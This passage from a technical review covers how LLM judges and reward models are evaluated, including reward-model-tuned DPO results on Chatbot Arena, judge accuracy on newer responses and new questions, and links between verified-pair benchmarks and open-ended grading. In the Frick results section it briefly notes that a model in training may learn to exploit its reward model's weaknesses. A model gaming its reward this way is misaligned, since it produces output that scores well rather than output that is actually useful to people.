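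A builder can separate the two abilities by running the judge again with the answer key in the prompt. If a judge scores 70% without the key and 95% with it, not knowing the answers accounts for about 25 of the 30 points it lost. This matters for prediction because a judge whose score depends mostly on solving problems is less useful on tasks that don't involve solving one.

### Reward models in training

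People test reward models mainly to find out whether training with them will produce a better language model. Testing this directly is expensive, but Frick and colleagues did it for nine reward models.

Frick and colleagues started with 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from users of Chatbot Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each. Every reward model scored all the responses, and its highest-scoring response to each prompt became the "chosen" response, with a lower-scoring one as the "rejected" response. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine tuned models and three untuned ones without knowing which was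 which, and cast 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy on MATH pairs | Average over PPE's five sources | Arena score of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1173 |
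| InternLM2-20B | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1172 |

The untuned Llama scored 1178, so tuning with four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. The scores have margins of about ±10 points. The best tuned model scored 44 points above the worst, which means visitors would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time.

Among the correctness scores, accuracy on the MATH pairs was the best single predictor of the Arena score. The correlation, calculated from the published figures, is 0.75 for MATH, 0.49 for MMLU-Pro, 0.41 for code, and about 0.15 for both GPQA and IFEval. Average accuracy over all five sources has a correlation of 0.60.

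Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the outcome better than any of the correctness scores did. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the outcome. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they gave most weight to the categories of prompt on which a reward model did worst, which would make sense if a model in training learns to exploit its reward model's weaknesses. How well a reward model ranked 20 other language models hardly predicted the outcome at all.

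Nine models are too few to distinguish between similar correlations. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the higher correlation for human votes than for maths could easily be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on one reward model, Athene-RM-70B. Without it, the correlation for maths falls from 0.75 to 0.61, and the one for average correctness falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

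The outcome also favoured the human votes, because visitors to Chatbot Arena supplied both the votes in the test and the votes that measured success. Those visitors like some things unrelated to correctness. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human votes fell slightly and those with correctness didn't change. If the outcome had been accuracy on new maths problems, correctness scores might well have predicted it better than human votes.

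The experiment was also limited to one small base model and nine popular reward models that all scored high on RewardBench. That narrow range of scores may be part of the reason RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. In DPO, the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses once, whereas in other methods it keeps scoring new responses as the model being trained changes, which gives that model more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The result is decent evidence that correctness scores, particularly in maths, are related to usefulness in training, but it isn't precise enough for choosing between two reward models with similar scores.

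### Newer responses and new questions

Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on weaker models' responses do worse on stronger models' responses. Their study, published at ICLR 2026, also tested whether retraining helps and how well judges do on new questions. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 maths problems, and from MMLU-Pro. The study used four weak models, mostly older, and five strong ones.

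Singh and colleagues trained three judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) in three ways: by imitating a teacher model's correct verdicts, by DPO, and by both together. Each judge had one version trained on pairs from the weak models and one trained on pairs from the strong models. The table shows two-order accuracies on the maths problems.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points |
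|---|---|
| Judges trained on weak responses, moved from weak to strong test pairs | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Strong test pairs, after retraining on strong responses | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Weak test pairs, after retraining on strong responses | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| New questions, compared with new responses to questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Outdated training must account for much of the drop, because in eight of nine cases the judges trained on strong responses did better on strong pairs than on weak ones. The first row alone would not show this, since strong models' mistakes might just be harder to spot. Retrained judges did only slightly worse on the older responses, so there is rarely a good reason to keep the old judge. For two of the three judges, continuing to train the old judge on new responses worked about as well as retraining. The results on MMLU-Pro were broadly similar.

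The last row has the largest losses. The responses were new in both conditions, but accuracy fell in 17 of 18 cases when the questions were also new. The judges had apparently learned something about the training questions, perhaps their answers, which fits the evidence that judges rely on solving the questions. A developer who reports accuracy on questions from the training set could overstate a judge's ability by several points, even if the responses are new.

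All the generators were open models from 2024 and early 2025, and the judges were small models. A large general-purpose model that judges from a prompt has no specialised training that could become outdated. It may still become less accurate as responses improve, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

### Answers without a key

There is little evidence on whether a judge's score on verified pairs predicts how well it judges essays, advice and research. A good test would run the same judges on verified pairs and on open-ended work that experts had graded carefully, then compare how the judges rank on each. The nearest substitutes use the human votes in MT-Bench, whose questions range from writing to maths.

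Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.6 when judges are ranked by their published agreement with the labels, or 0.5 when they are ranked by Cohen's kappa. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Some of these differences in rank are noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are only 0.6 points apart on average.

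Li and colleagues found closer agreement. Across six test sets, including these two, the rank correlations in two-order accuracy averaged 0.87. But they tested only seven judges, with wide gaps in ability. Two-order accuracy also penalises order effects on every set, regardless of what the labels record, which alone would make the rankings more similar.

Both results suggest that a judge with a very low score on verified pairs will probably do poorly on open-ended work, but that the score only weakly predicts the ranking of good judges. MT-Bench is also a questionable substitute for careful grading, since people agreed with one another on only about four votes in five.

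*Legal Research Bench* (2026) comes closer to real open-ended work. It compares judges with the majority verdict of experts who graded legal research answers against rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts almost equally well (kappas of 0.726 and 0.715), although they were 15 points apart on JudgeBench when Norman and colleagues tested them. Norman and colleagues had switched off both models' reasoning, which may explain the difference. The judges in *Legal Research Bench* also had the rubrics, which describe what a good answer contains, much as an answer key would.

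Response pairs can't measure how harsh a judge is. The judge has to pick one of the two responses, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can get the same score. In the legal results, the Gemini judge was harsher than the experts. It failed more than three items that the experts passed for each item it passed that the experts failed. GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced, which was one reason for choosing it as the benchmark's judge.

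Advice can also go wrong by leaving something out. Li and colleagues tested judges on 139 pairs with four types of inserted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy (76.3%) but got only 36.7% right when the error was a missing qualification. Llama 3.3 70B, third from last overall, got 56.7% of these right. There were only 30 such pairs, so the judges' ranking on them is uncertain. Still, a missing qualification can matter a great deal in legal or medical advice, and maths problems with numerical answers hardly test whether a judge would notice one.

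Even in mathematics, some work has no answer key. Tests of judges on written proofs still depend on human graders. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes the graders' labels as hard to do without, because such proofs can't be checked automatically and grading them is often subjective.

Training experiments provide indirect evidence of how much correctness and conversational quality have in common. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on maths problems and rewarded when a verifier accepted its answer. Another was trained on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model's score as the reward.

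| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths with a verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Rewarding correct answers improved the model's conversation considerably, but only about half as much as using the reward model did on AlpacaEval 2. The two methods were nearly equal on maths. Another language model judged the chat answers, so the size of the gap depends partly on that model's preferences. The experiment also tested models that write answers rather than models that judge them. If judging works similarly, skill at recognising correct answers would help a judge assess open-ended work, but the judge would still miss much of what people value in it.
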